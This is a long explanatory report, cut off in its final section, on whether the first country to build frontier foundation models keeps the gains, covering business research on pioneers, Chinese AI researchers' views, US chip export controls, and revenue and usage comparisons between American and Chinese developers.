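# First-mover advantage in national AI competition: why countries that are behind fear losing the gains, and what that fear does to safety

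## Foundation models, and what it means to build one first

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer trains on a broad range of data and that the developer or others can then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on foundation models. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest ones, and both governments regard the technology as a field of national competition. A recurring worry in that competition, especially in the country that is behind, is first-mover advantage, a gain that goes to whoever does something first and that later arrivals cannot fully win back. Whether foundation models offer such a gain depends on how developers build them, what they cost, and what a country would be first to do.

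### Training, adaptation and cost

Bommasani and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University. They wrote that the underlying technology was decades old but that its scale had changed. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and could do a passable job on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do.

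Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous body of data, mostly without human labels. A language model receives text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next token. After each round of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining produces the foundation model. The developer or a customer then fine-tunes the model for one purpose by training it further on a much smaller set of data, such as a hospital's records of past treatments. Chatbot developers also collect people's ratings of the model's answers and train it towards the answers that people prefer.

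Most of the cost of a foundation model comes from pretraining. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Fine-tuning costs far less, and a single answer costs very little, though the total adds up for a business that needs millions of answers a day. The developer pays for pretraining only once, so the average cost per use falls as use grows, which economists call economies of scale. A model can be reused very widely. By the end of 2025, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress.

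English translations of Chinese sources sometimes use "basic model" where others use "foundation model", because the Chinese word *jichu* can mean either. In November 2023 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, complained at a forum in Shenzhen that Chinese companies were wasting resources by repeatedly building what South China Morning Post (2023) translated as "foundation models", Fortune (2023) as "foundational large models" and the trade site BTW Media as "basic large language models". *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the Chinese standards committee TC260, formally defines the term as a deep neural network that learns from large amounts of data for general goals and suits many downstream tasks, which matches the Stanford definition almost word for word. So a researcher in China who regrets the country's weakness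 in "basic models" means the most expensive and general systems, not simple ones.

### Compute, chips and copying

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The capability gap between two countries is the gap between their best models, which researchers express as a difference in test scores or a lag in months.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Performance rises predictably with the amount of compute a developer uses, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, so a better model usually requires more chips. American companies design most of the best chips, and since October 2022 the United States has used that position to impose export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

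A developer with less compute can build on other developers' models. One way is to start from an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model is available only through its developer's website, app or paid interface. Another way is distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This avoids much of the original training, although USCC adds that the student usually remains weaker than the teacher. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling their closed models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

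### Three meanings of "first"

A country can be first to build a capability, first to sell it, or first to use it widely across its economy. People who disagree about the AI race often mean different things by "first".

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) distinguished the "product pioneer", which makes the first working model of a product, from the "market pioneer", which makes the first sale. In their example, the mainframe computer, the University of Pennsylvania built the ENIAC, Remington-Rand sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau in 1951, and IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955. Language models took a similar path. Google engineers devised the Transformer, the design behind most of today's foundation models, and published it in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a commercial product.

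Wide use, or diffusion, is different again, because a country can put to work what others have invented. China has made this an explicit aim. China's State Council, in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), called for AI in virtually every industry and part of society over the following decade, and the State Council set a target for the uptake of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications: over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Li has pressed the same case from the business side. China needs a million applications and not a hundred big models, he said in 2023, and in 2025 he called models and chips without applications "essentially meaningless", as TMTPost reported in *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*. (Baidu launched two new models of its own at the same event.)

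Each kind of lead brings a different reward. Being first to build probably matters most in weapons, code-breaking or research, where the best model may do something the next best cannot. Being first to sell brings revenue to companies. Productivity gains come when factories, hospitals and offices change how they work, and a country could get many of them with models that are foreign or some months old. China may therefore be losing the race to build models and still be likely to win the race to apply them.

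### What business economists know about going first

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) gives the classic account. A pioneer can gain technological leadership through experience, patents or success in research. It can acquire scarce resources before its rivals do. It can also benefit from switching costs, the trouble and expense customers face when they change products. Lieberman's later encyclopedia entry, *first mover advantage* (2010), adds network effects, which arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join.

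All of these have some counterpart in foundation models:

- Technological leadership lasts as long as a developer can keep its methods to itself, and OpenAI withheld even the size and architecture of GPT-4.
- The scarce resources are chips, good data and the few engineers who can build at the frontier, and an early developer can tie up all of them.
- Switching costs build up when a business fine-tunes a model on its own records and writes its software around it, since a change of supplier means doing much of that work again.
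- Network effects come from users' conversations, which supply training data that makes the model better, though Vipra and Korinek judged this effect minor next to economies of scale.

Lieberman doubts that seizing resources early gives firms much of an advantage in practice. AI chips may be an exception because a government is keeping them from one of the competitors, which has little to do with who bought first.

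Vipra and Korinek inferred from the high fixed costs that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one producer can serve everybody more cheaply than several can, with intense competition among less capable models. But in October 2024 Korinek, writing for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, described fierce competition at the frontier, with at least 14 companies in the field. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes competition as strong for now but retains the concern that economies of scale may concentrate the market later.

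Late movers have advantages too. They can copy what worked, avoid what failed, use the pioneer's research without paying for it, and buy newer equipment. Lieberman emphasizes the point when an industry settles on a "dominant design", because a company that enters then avoids the costly experiments that came before. The evidence for the late-mover advantage is better than the old business slogan about getting there first suggests.

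Most studies up to the 1980s favoured pioneers, which appeared to hold around 30% of their markets. Golder and Tellis found two faults in that work. The databases left out companies that had failed, and they relied on companies to describe themselves, so 52% of the firms in one database counted as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used magazines and books published when each product was new. Among 36 product categories, 47% of the true market pioneers had failed, their average market share was 10%, and only 11% still led. In the categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led for five years. The companies that led during a product's early growth did much better, with a failure rate of 8% and an average share of 28%. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

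That last comparison is biased in favor of the followers, because Golder and Tellis picked out the early leaders by their success, while their pioneers include the failures. The figures therefore don't show that a company will do well by waiting, but they do show that the first seller often loses its place. Later work supports this, at least under some conditions. The UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, which reviews almost forty years of this research, quotes Lieberman's own verdict that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". It also describes a 2016 study of European mobile operators, in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their lead in market share and profit once the third generation arrived. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that, across 36 product categories, pioneers had smaller market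 shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology.

The pace of technical change therefore matters a great deal. The management scholars Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in 2005 that pioneers are best able to keep their lead when both the market and the technology change slowly. Vipra and Korinek applied this to foundation models in 2023. They judged that the technology was moving fairly slowly, with occasional jumps, while the market was growing fast. Under those conditions, a leader could keep its position only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. The technology has moved quickly since then, which on Suarez and Lanzolla's reasoning should make the leader's position harder to hold. But Vipra and Korinek made an exception for models that can improve themselves, in which case a developer that invests enough up front might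 turn rapid change into a lasting lead.

All this research is about companies, and a country can keep a lead that its companies lose. Remington-Rand gave way to IBM, and Google lost the first sale to OpenAI, but the lead stayed in the United States both times. A lead can also move abroad. Golder and Tellis's list includes Xerox and Magnavox, the American pioneers of the fax machine and the video game, which lost their leads to Sharp and Nintendo of Japan. A race between countries also need not have a finish. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI may be a perpetual race, in which developers compete to stay ahead and whoever is first holds that position only for a while.

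### From ChatGPT to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two months after the United States announced broad controls on chip exports. Chinese laboratories already had some experience with large language models, and Ding and Xiao reviewed 26 of their models in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (April 2023). After ChatGPT, so many Chinese companies released their own models that state media celebrated a "Hundred Model War", which Li and other critics thought wasteful. Li was still attacking the idea at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024 (China Media Project).

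In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Many people took it as proof that a follower can catch up. That August, China's State Council published a plan for AI across the economy. By June 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged that China led the world in open models. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind.

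### Four views

Some researchers in China fear that their country is falling further behind in building foundation models, and that whoever builds the strongest ones first will keep most of the gains. Those who expect the first builder to keep them argue that a lead in AI makes it easier to get further ahead, possibly far enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the leader dominate all rivals. Others reply that a follower loses little, since it can copy, distil and download what the leader paid to discover and then profit from using it widely. Still others hold that no country gains from racing, because haste makes dangerous systems more likely and the harm would spread beyond the winner's borders.

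People disagree about whether the capability gap between the United States and China is growing, which is a question of measurement, and about whether a lead compounds. The second question depends mainly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. If that works well enough, the record of pioneers in razors and fax machines may be a poor guide. The remaining questions are about safety. Does being behind make a developer take more risk? And would a country that is behind ever agree to pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, if it believed that the slowdown would preserve its rival's lead?

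## Why some researchers in China fear falling further behind

### A presentation to the premier

In March 2024 China's premier, Li Qiang, toured the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a private non-profit research organisation, and saw a slide presentation on the state of Chinese AI. The South China Morning Post reported the contents of the slides from state television's coverage. According to the slides, China was falling short of the United States because its work in the field was "littered with many essential challenges in theory and technologies". The biggest challenge was dependence on Llama, a family of open-weight language models that the American company Meta had first released a year earlier. Chinese developers had built most of their language models on it, which left the country with "a serious lack of self-sufficiency".

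Llama was free, but Chinese developers who built on it depended on what Meta chose to publish and when. Training a large model from scratch in China was also hard. A model with 100 billion parameters has to run across many chips at once, and China had dozens of domestic chip designs from different families, with different software, which made training at that scale "very unstable." Developers also had to produce accurate answers that respected the state's ideology, a problem the presenters considered special to China.

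It isn't clear who gave the warning. Mendoza (2024), in *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned*, attributed it to researchers at BAAI. But state television named no author, and the slides on screen carried the logo of Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up that works with the academy. Zhipu confirmed that it had attended and mentioned that it had already built a 100-billion-parameter model. If the slides were Zhipu's, the warning about foreign models came from a company that had its own model to offer. Even so, Chinese laboratories did depend on foreign models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), also describes them building on Llama in the rush that followed ChatGPT.

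Li Qiang responded by promising developers more room. Frank Chen reported in the same newspaper that the premier wanted more tolerance for trial and error, and lighter supervision within the limits of security. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, saw a shift "from absolute control toward development" and attributed it to a weak economy and the fear of falling behind the United States. This is one analyst's interpretation of a single tour, but it suggests the fear was already affecting regulation in 2024.

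The dependence on Llama didn't last. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook it as the most downloaded open model on Hugging Face, according to Liu's CNN analysis, *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. China now had open models that other countries built on. The worry about falling behind remained, but by the start of 2026 it was mainly about chips and research.

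### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Several people who build China's leading models discussed with unusual frankness how far behind they were. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) gives an abridged translation of the transcript, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) gives another, which differs in places.

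Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, had convened the meeting. Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and Chinese developers had enjoyed a very good year in open models, but Tang advised the audience not to take much comfort from this. He said some people might think that Chinese models had overtaken American ones, but the gap "might still be widening", because most American models are closed. Chinese developers, he said, were playing in open source "to make ourselves feel good". Geopolitechs reports him saying only that the gap "may not have narrowed". Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) is closer to the stronger version and reports that speakers warned the gap remained wide and could grow.

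Tang argued in part that people were making the wrong comparison. A ranking of open models leaves out America's best ones, so China appears to lead. That error is easy to correct, since anyone with an account can test a closed model. The argument is stronger for systems that American companies have built but not yet released, because outsiders can't test them, so a researcher in Beijing has reason to suspect that the true gap is larger than public scores show. But Tang offered no measurement, and a hidden gap could be shrinking as easily as growing.

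The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Qwen at Alibaba, called this a dangerous question, since nobody is supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion. He then put the chance at 20% and said that even this was very optimistic. (Liu quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", but both translations of the transcript have a plain 20%.)

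Lin's main reason was compute. He said the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much. OpenAI and its American rivals were putting a huge share of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while Lin's side used most of its compute just to meet its delivery commitments. He also described a missed chance in 2021, when Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether models would still be Transformers in three years, about the time it takes to bring out a new chip. Lin replied that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba. In 2026, with Transformers still in use and Lin still at Alibaba, he wished he had pushed the chip team harder.

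"Fear" may be too strong a word for what Lin felt. In Geopolitechs' version, Li Guangmi asked Lin whether the growing compute gap frightened him. Lin answered that people in the field couldn't let themselves be afraid, and that he could accept not being the best in the world as long as his models solved real problems.

Yao Shunyu, who had recently left OpenAI for Tencent, was much more hopeful and thought the probability of a Chinese leader in AI was "quite high". He said Chinese teams very quickly reproduce what others discover and often improve on it, as they had with electric vehicles. But to lead, he said, China needed its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and business customers who would pay for AI. Above all, it needed more people willing to take risks.

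According to Yao, Chinese researchers prefer problems that others have already shown can be solved. Pretraining is very hard, but once others had proved it worked, Chinese teams were confident they could master it within months. They were less keen on long-term memory or continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, because nobody knew how to do these things or whether they were possible. Yao thought part of the difference was due to OpenAI's earlier start. But when Li Guangmi asked which company was most likely to lead a new paradigm in 2027, Yao named OpenAI.

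Lin and Yao both thought Chinese companies could follow well, and both saw compute and caution as obstacles to leading. They disagreed about whether a good follower eventually becomes a leader. That has happened in electric cars, but it may be harder in a field where the basic method keeps changing. The research on companies suggests that rapid technical change usually helps newcomers at the expense of pioneers. But the newcomers who benefit are those who introduce the new technology, while a company that waits to copy each new method starts behind each time.

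Yao also explained why a modest gap could matter commercially. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks a day. The best model completes eight or nine, and a weaker one five or six. The engineer doesn't know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so somebody has to check them all. Businesses will therefore pay a large premium for the best model, and Yao expected the difference between strong and slightly weaker models to grow in that market. He saw much less of this among ordinary users, most of whom treat a chatbot as a better search engine.

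Premier Li Qiang has expressed the same concern in political terms. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he proposed an international organisation to develop AI jointly. According to TechCentral's *Chinese premier takes aim at 'AI monopoly'* (2025), the aim was to keep the technology from becoming exclusive to a few nations or companies.

### Good scores and poor products

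Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer who is now an assistant professor at Peking University, has argued that China's models are worse than their test results suggest. "On paper, every big tech company in China has a good model," he said on the podcast *Into Asia*, according to Index.vn, but he didn't think the models were good enough in practice. He blamed "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model to score well on benchmark tests at the expense of practical performance.

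Zhang's other complaint was speed. He estimated that Google can complete a full round of training, including pretraining and the later stages, in three months, while ByteDance needs about half a year. At those rates, Google's engineers get four chances a year to find out what works, and ByteDance's get two. Zhang also thought ByteDance had much weaker infrastructure and poorer data. He suggested that some companies distil American models because they haven't built good data sources of their own, which may hold them back later.

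He believed that these weaknesses perpetuate themselves, because a worse model attracts few users with important work, its developer learns little from them, and the next version is also worse. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek thought such feedback was a minor advantage. It may matter more now that businesses use models for long tasks such as maintaining software, where a record of what failed is more useful than an ordinary chat. A large Chinese company could get some of this data without winning customers abroad. Yao said that Tencent could learn from its own employees' use of its models, whereas a start-up has to buy such data from a few suppliers.

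Zhang's figures are one former insider's estimates, mostly about one company. But Yao made a similar criticism. He thought Chinese laboratories gave too much weight to leaderboards, and he praised DeepSeek for caring more about how a model feels in use. He gave Claude as an example, saying that it might not top the programming rankings but everyone knew it was among the most usable models. American developers also tune their models to tests, so high Chinese scores are misleading only if Chinese developers do it more. Zhang and Yao both have the experience to judge whether they do, but neither gave any data.

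### From scarce chips to borrowed ideas

The researchers' complaints together explain how a country can produce good models year after year and still not lead. The explanation begins with the supply of chips. American export controls keep the best ones out of China, and Chinese manufacturers can't fill the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put the best American AI chips at about five times the power of the best from Huawei, China's leading designer, and used the companies' own plans to project that the ratio would reach seventeen by 2027. Blablová and Rahman are more positive about Chinese hardware in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They find that it has been catching up on a range of measures, but agree that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, the American market leader.

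Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system the company showed in July 2026 that connects 8,192 chips. This approach works fairly well for training but is an expensive way to serve users. Engineers also have to spend time adapting each model to Huawei's hardware. And there aren't enough of the chips, because controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many China can produce.

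The Chinese government is partly responsible for the shortage. President Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's newest design. But as of early 2026, Beijing had not officially cleared the chip for import, because the government wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Liu cites a Reuters report that Beijing had given DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent conditional permission to buy some H200s.

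Estimates of the resulting gap in compute vary with what people compare:

- Lin's range of ten to a hundred times was an impression of the two countries' total compute.
- 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from a non-profit that gives career advice, puts the American total at roughly 16 times the Chinese.
- The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected in late 2026 that the ratio between the two countries' top laboratories would be about 10 to 1.

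A company with few chips generally uses them to serve customers first, which leaves less computing time for experiments. A cloud business such as Alibaba's has contracts to meet. Chinese start-ups have fewer investors to draw on than American ones and must show sooner that they can make money. If a model becomes more popular, the shortage can get worse, at least until the company earns enough to buy more chips and finds a willing seller.

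Research gets whatever computing power is left. This needn't stop a company from training a good model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have more trouble affecting an individual training run than a whole ecosystem. A company that already knows what to train can usually gather enough chips for one big run, but finding out what to train takes many smaller runs, most of which fail. Lin said that in Qwen's early days his team couldn't run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it built one with 1.8 billion for experiments. Universities had even less computing power. Tang recalled visiting Tsinghua professors who had one suitable chip or none when companies had ten thousand, although he thought the difference had since fallen to about ten times.

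The next big method is more likely to appear where laboratories have enough chips to run experiments that fail. Pretraining on enormous amounts of text was one such method, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, was the next. Li Guangmi credited OpenAI with driving both. Once a method is public and clearly works, a Chinese laboratory can skip the failed experiments, use its few chips on the version that succeeded, and often run it more efficiently. Copying is a sensible use of scarce compute, but the laboratory has to wait for someone else's discovery, and its engineers get less practice at making their own. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream and estimates that China's lag would roughly double without that advantage.

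A shortage of chips can push laboratories to use them more efficiently. Lin said that rich laboratories waste chips on models that turn out to be useless, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and hardware to work together, which the rich have little incentive to do. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, told the summit that his team had doubled what its model learns from each token of training data. Tang wanted the field to measure "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability per unit of money or compute, and expected efficiency to matter more as scaling alone brought smaller returns.

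More efficient training methods do less to help Chinese laboratories catch up if American companies can use them too. Chinese laboratories publish many of their models and methods, so an American company can adopt a technique that halves the cost of training and apply it to ten times as many chips. Such a technique helps a follower close the gap only if the leader doesn't learn it, or if extra compute stops being useful.

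This account explains why China stays behind better than it explains why China would fall *further* behind. Li Guangmi remarked that each leading company's compute grows about tenfold a year. If that is roughly right and both countries grow at the same pace, a tenfold disadvantage remains a delay of about a year. The delay could lengthen if the ratio of American to Chinese compute rose, copying became harder, or discoveries started to speed up further discoveries. Lin and Tang didn't separate these possibilities, and American policy has since made the first more likely.

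### The limits on rented chips

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting time on them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore and sending its data there. When Graylin and colleagues visited Shanghai in July 2026, they found that training China's most advanced models still relied largely on such rentals, using Nvidia Blackwell machines run by foreign partners.

On 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule to restrict the practice. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how it works. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will give a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. Suppliers must add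 together the capacity of linked data centres and count access through intermediaries. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if the data centre later starts renting them to a Chinese company on that scale.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* (SI, for "super intelligence", means AI) gives it as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, presumably because each of those does more. Both numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips in the data centres American companies use for frontier training. A Chinese start-up could still rent enough chips to fine-tune a model or run experiments, but renting enough to train a leading model would require someone to obtain a licence.

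The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies that report to the department. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier must assume the worst about them. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of breaking understandings between the two countries.

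Some effects appeared within days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed new models because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now had spare capacity. DeepSeek was moving its software to Huawei's chips. According to the same article, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform 50 quadrillion when running a trained model.

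It is too early to say how much the rule will slow Chinese developers. The 90 days run into February 2027, the government may grant licences, and companies have found ways round earlier controls. But the rule affects the chips Chinese laboratories were using for their largest training runs, so it adds to the shortage Lin described in January. It also strengthens the argument of those who already feared a growing gap.

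### Who disagrees

Many people in Chinese AI share the fear only partly or not at all. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who sat on the AGI-Next panel, compared AI to the internet. He said the internet also began in the United States, but China caught up quickly and then produced world-leading applications such as WeChat. Yang regarded AI as a technology for making products and expected Chinese companies to push it to its limits, first for consumers and then for businesses. Robin Li's call for more applications and fewer models reflects a similar view.

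Tang was more hopeful about China's young researchers than about the present gap. He thought some of them now dared to take risks, and he wanted the government to help free them from delivery work. Li Guangmi closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute for the industry. It would be unfair to dismiss Tang's warning as lobbying. A founder who wants help for the industry has a reason to emphasize how far behind China is, but Tang also had shares to sell to the public that month, which gave him a reason to play down the gap.

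China's leaders have sounded confident in public. In his new year address for 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of AI models "racing ahead" and of breakthroughs in Chinese chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry are pursuing several goals as well as frontier models, including efficiency, the spread of AI through the economy, and its use in physical machines. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but they aren't typical. If that is right, researchers at the frontier may be correct about their own field and still give a misleading picture of how the country is doing.

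Alvin Graylin and colleagues heard similar views in Shanghai. Chinese laboratories wanted more advanced chips, but they had reorganised their work around the shortage, which Graylin called "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Laboratory staff generally described AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term aim among several. People who think of AGI that way have less reason to believe that whoever builds it first will keep most of the gains.

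These conversations took place at a trade conference, where companies want to look resilient, and four months before the new American rule. Renting chips abroad was one way the laboratories had been coping.

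## The case that the first country to build keeps the gains

People who expect the first country to keep its gains think each gain helps pay for the next. A better model earns more money, which buys more chips, which are used to train a better one. Customers also build their work around the leader's products, investors and researchers gather in the leading country, other countries adopt its technical standards, and the leader can keep its best model to itself. So although these people accept that Chinese laboratories can cope with a shortage of chips, they doubt that coping is enough to catch up.

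The evidence is strongest on money. American developers earn and spend far more than Chinese ones, and the head of one leading Chinese laboratory has told investors that cost limits what it can train. The evidence on customers' habits is mixed, and there is little evidence on talent or standards. An American company withheld an important model in 2026, but a Chinese company came close to matching it after about four months.

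### Revenue, chips and better models

Customers will pay a premium for the best model, as Yao argued at the Beijing summit. The company with the most revenue can then afford to train the most expensive model. If both points hold, a small lead should grow.

In September 2026 Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated what the main developers earn. Its measure was annual recurring revenue, which is a company's latest monthly revenue times twelve. This suits companies that are growing fast, though it assumes that a good month will repeat itself. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) and Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) report the figures:

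| Developer | Annual recurring revenue |
|--|--|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | $1.6 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion |

All Chinese models together bring in about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what the two American companies report. The gap in spending is somewhat smaller. Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the 2025 total, and puts China's build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level (ChinaTechNews, *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*, 2026). The credit-rating agency Moody's similarly projected that the six largest American cloud companies would spend over $785 billion in 2026, about six times as much as their Chinese peers (Caixin Global,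 *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers*, 2026).

Rhodium calculates that the revenue of China's AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's spending. The American figure isn't much higher, at about 13%, if you divide the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn by the $785 billion of American spending. This comparison is crude, since the cloud companies build data centres for many other purposes, but it suggests that revenue from models doesn't yet cover the cost of the chips in either country. Microsoft, Alphabet, Alibaba and Tencent can draw on the profits of older businesses, and start-ups rely on investors.

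Chinese companies have less of both. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in the second quarter of 2026 while its net profit fell 75%, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, and the company then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for more AI. In a leaked call with investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now." Liang had a reason to say this because he was raising money, but Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, also thinks that finance will probably hold China back more than export controls in the long run.

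Part of the revenue gap comes from how Chinese developers choose to release and price their models. When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can sell the model too, and by November 2026 about 20 providers were charging less than Zhipu for Zhipu's own GLM-5.3 Flash. Chinese developers also charge very little. According to Expansión, a typical task costs 4 to 50 cents with a Chinese model and $2 to $4 with one of Anthropic's. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account, Chinese models process 46.4% of all tokens and American models 35.7%. Anthropic has only 14.8% of the tokens but receives more than half of the money, Exame reports.

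Customers pay heavily for quality, as the first-mover argument requires, but they choose the best model regardless of who was first. Anthropic released its first chatbot after ChatGPT and now earns more than OpenAI, although the money has stayed in the United States.

Whether the revenue gap between American and Chinese AI companies is growing depends on whether you measure it as a ratio or in dollars. Zhipu's recurring revenue rose twentyfold between January and August 2026. Anthropic's rose from about $45 billion in the spring to $65 billion in September. That is a much smaller percentage increase, but the additional $20 billion or so is nearly twice what all Chinese models earn. Data centres show the same pattern. According to Caixin Global, the International Energy Agency expects American capacity to grow from 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 100 by 2030, and China's from 28 to 67.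 China's capacity would grow faster in percentage terms, but the American lead would widen from 24 gigawatts to 33.

The Chinese state could also pay for chips itself, so that laboratories' access to them would not depend on revenue. It does this to some extent, since more than 60% of investment in Chinese AI chips and servers came from state-linked sources, according to Rhodium's figures in TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*. Wright doubts that the government will finance frontier laboratories directly, but if it does, low revenue will matter much less.

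### Habits, tools and the cost of switching

Switching costs could keep people with an early product even after a rival catches up. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) compared how much people around the world use American and Chinese chatbots. They used the data company Similarweb's estimates of monthly website visits to 7 American and 13 Chinese services from 135 countries between April 2024 and August 2025. They included a service if it came from a major company, had more than a million visits a month, and used a model ranked in the top hundred on Hugging Face.

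Total visits more than tripled in that time, from 2.4 billion a month to nearly 8.2 billion. American services had over 97% of them in 2024 and still had about 93% in August 2025. When DeepSeek released R1, monthly visits to Chinese services jumped from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, and their share rose from 3% to 13% before falling back to about 6%. The Chinese share was higher in 2025 than in 2024 in all 135 countries. It grew most in developing countries and in those with close ties to China. In Yemen it went from 5.1% to 35.3%, and in the United States from 0.4% to 4.4%.

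Wang and Siler-Evans looked at three possible reasons for the American lead and rejected them all:

- Price probably matters little to ordinary users, because every major service has a free version and about 98% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing.
- Chinese models have largely caught up in the number of languages they support.
- China does more AI diplomacy than the United States, with 401 embassy announcements about cooperation against 304, so diplomacy can't explain why its models have fewer users.

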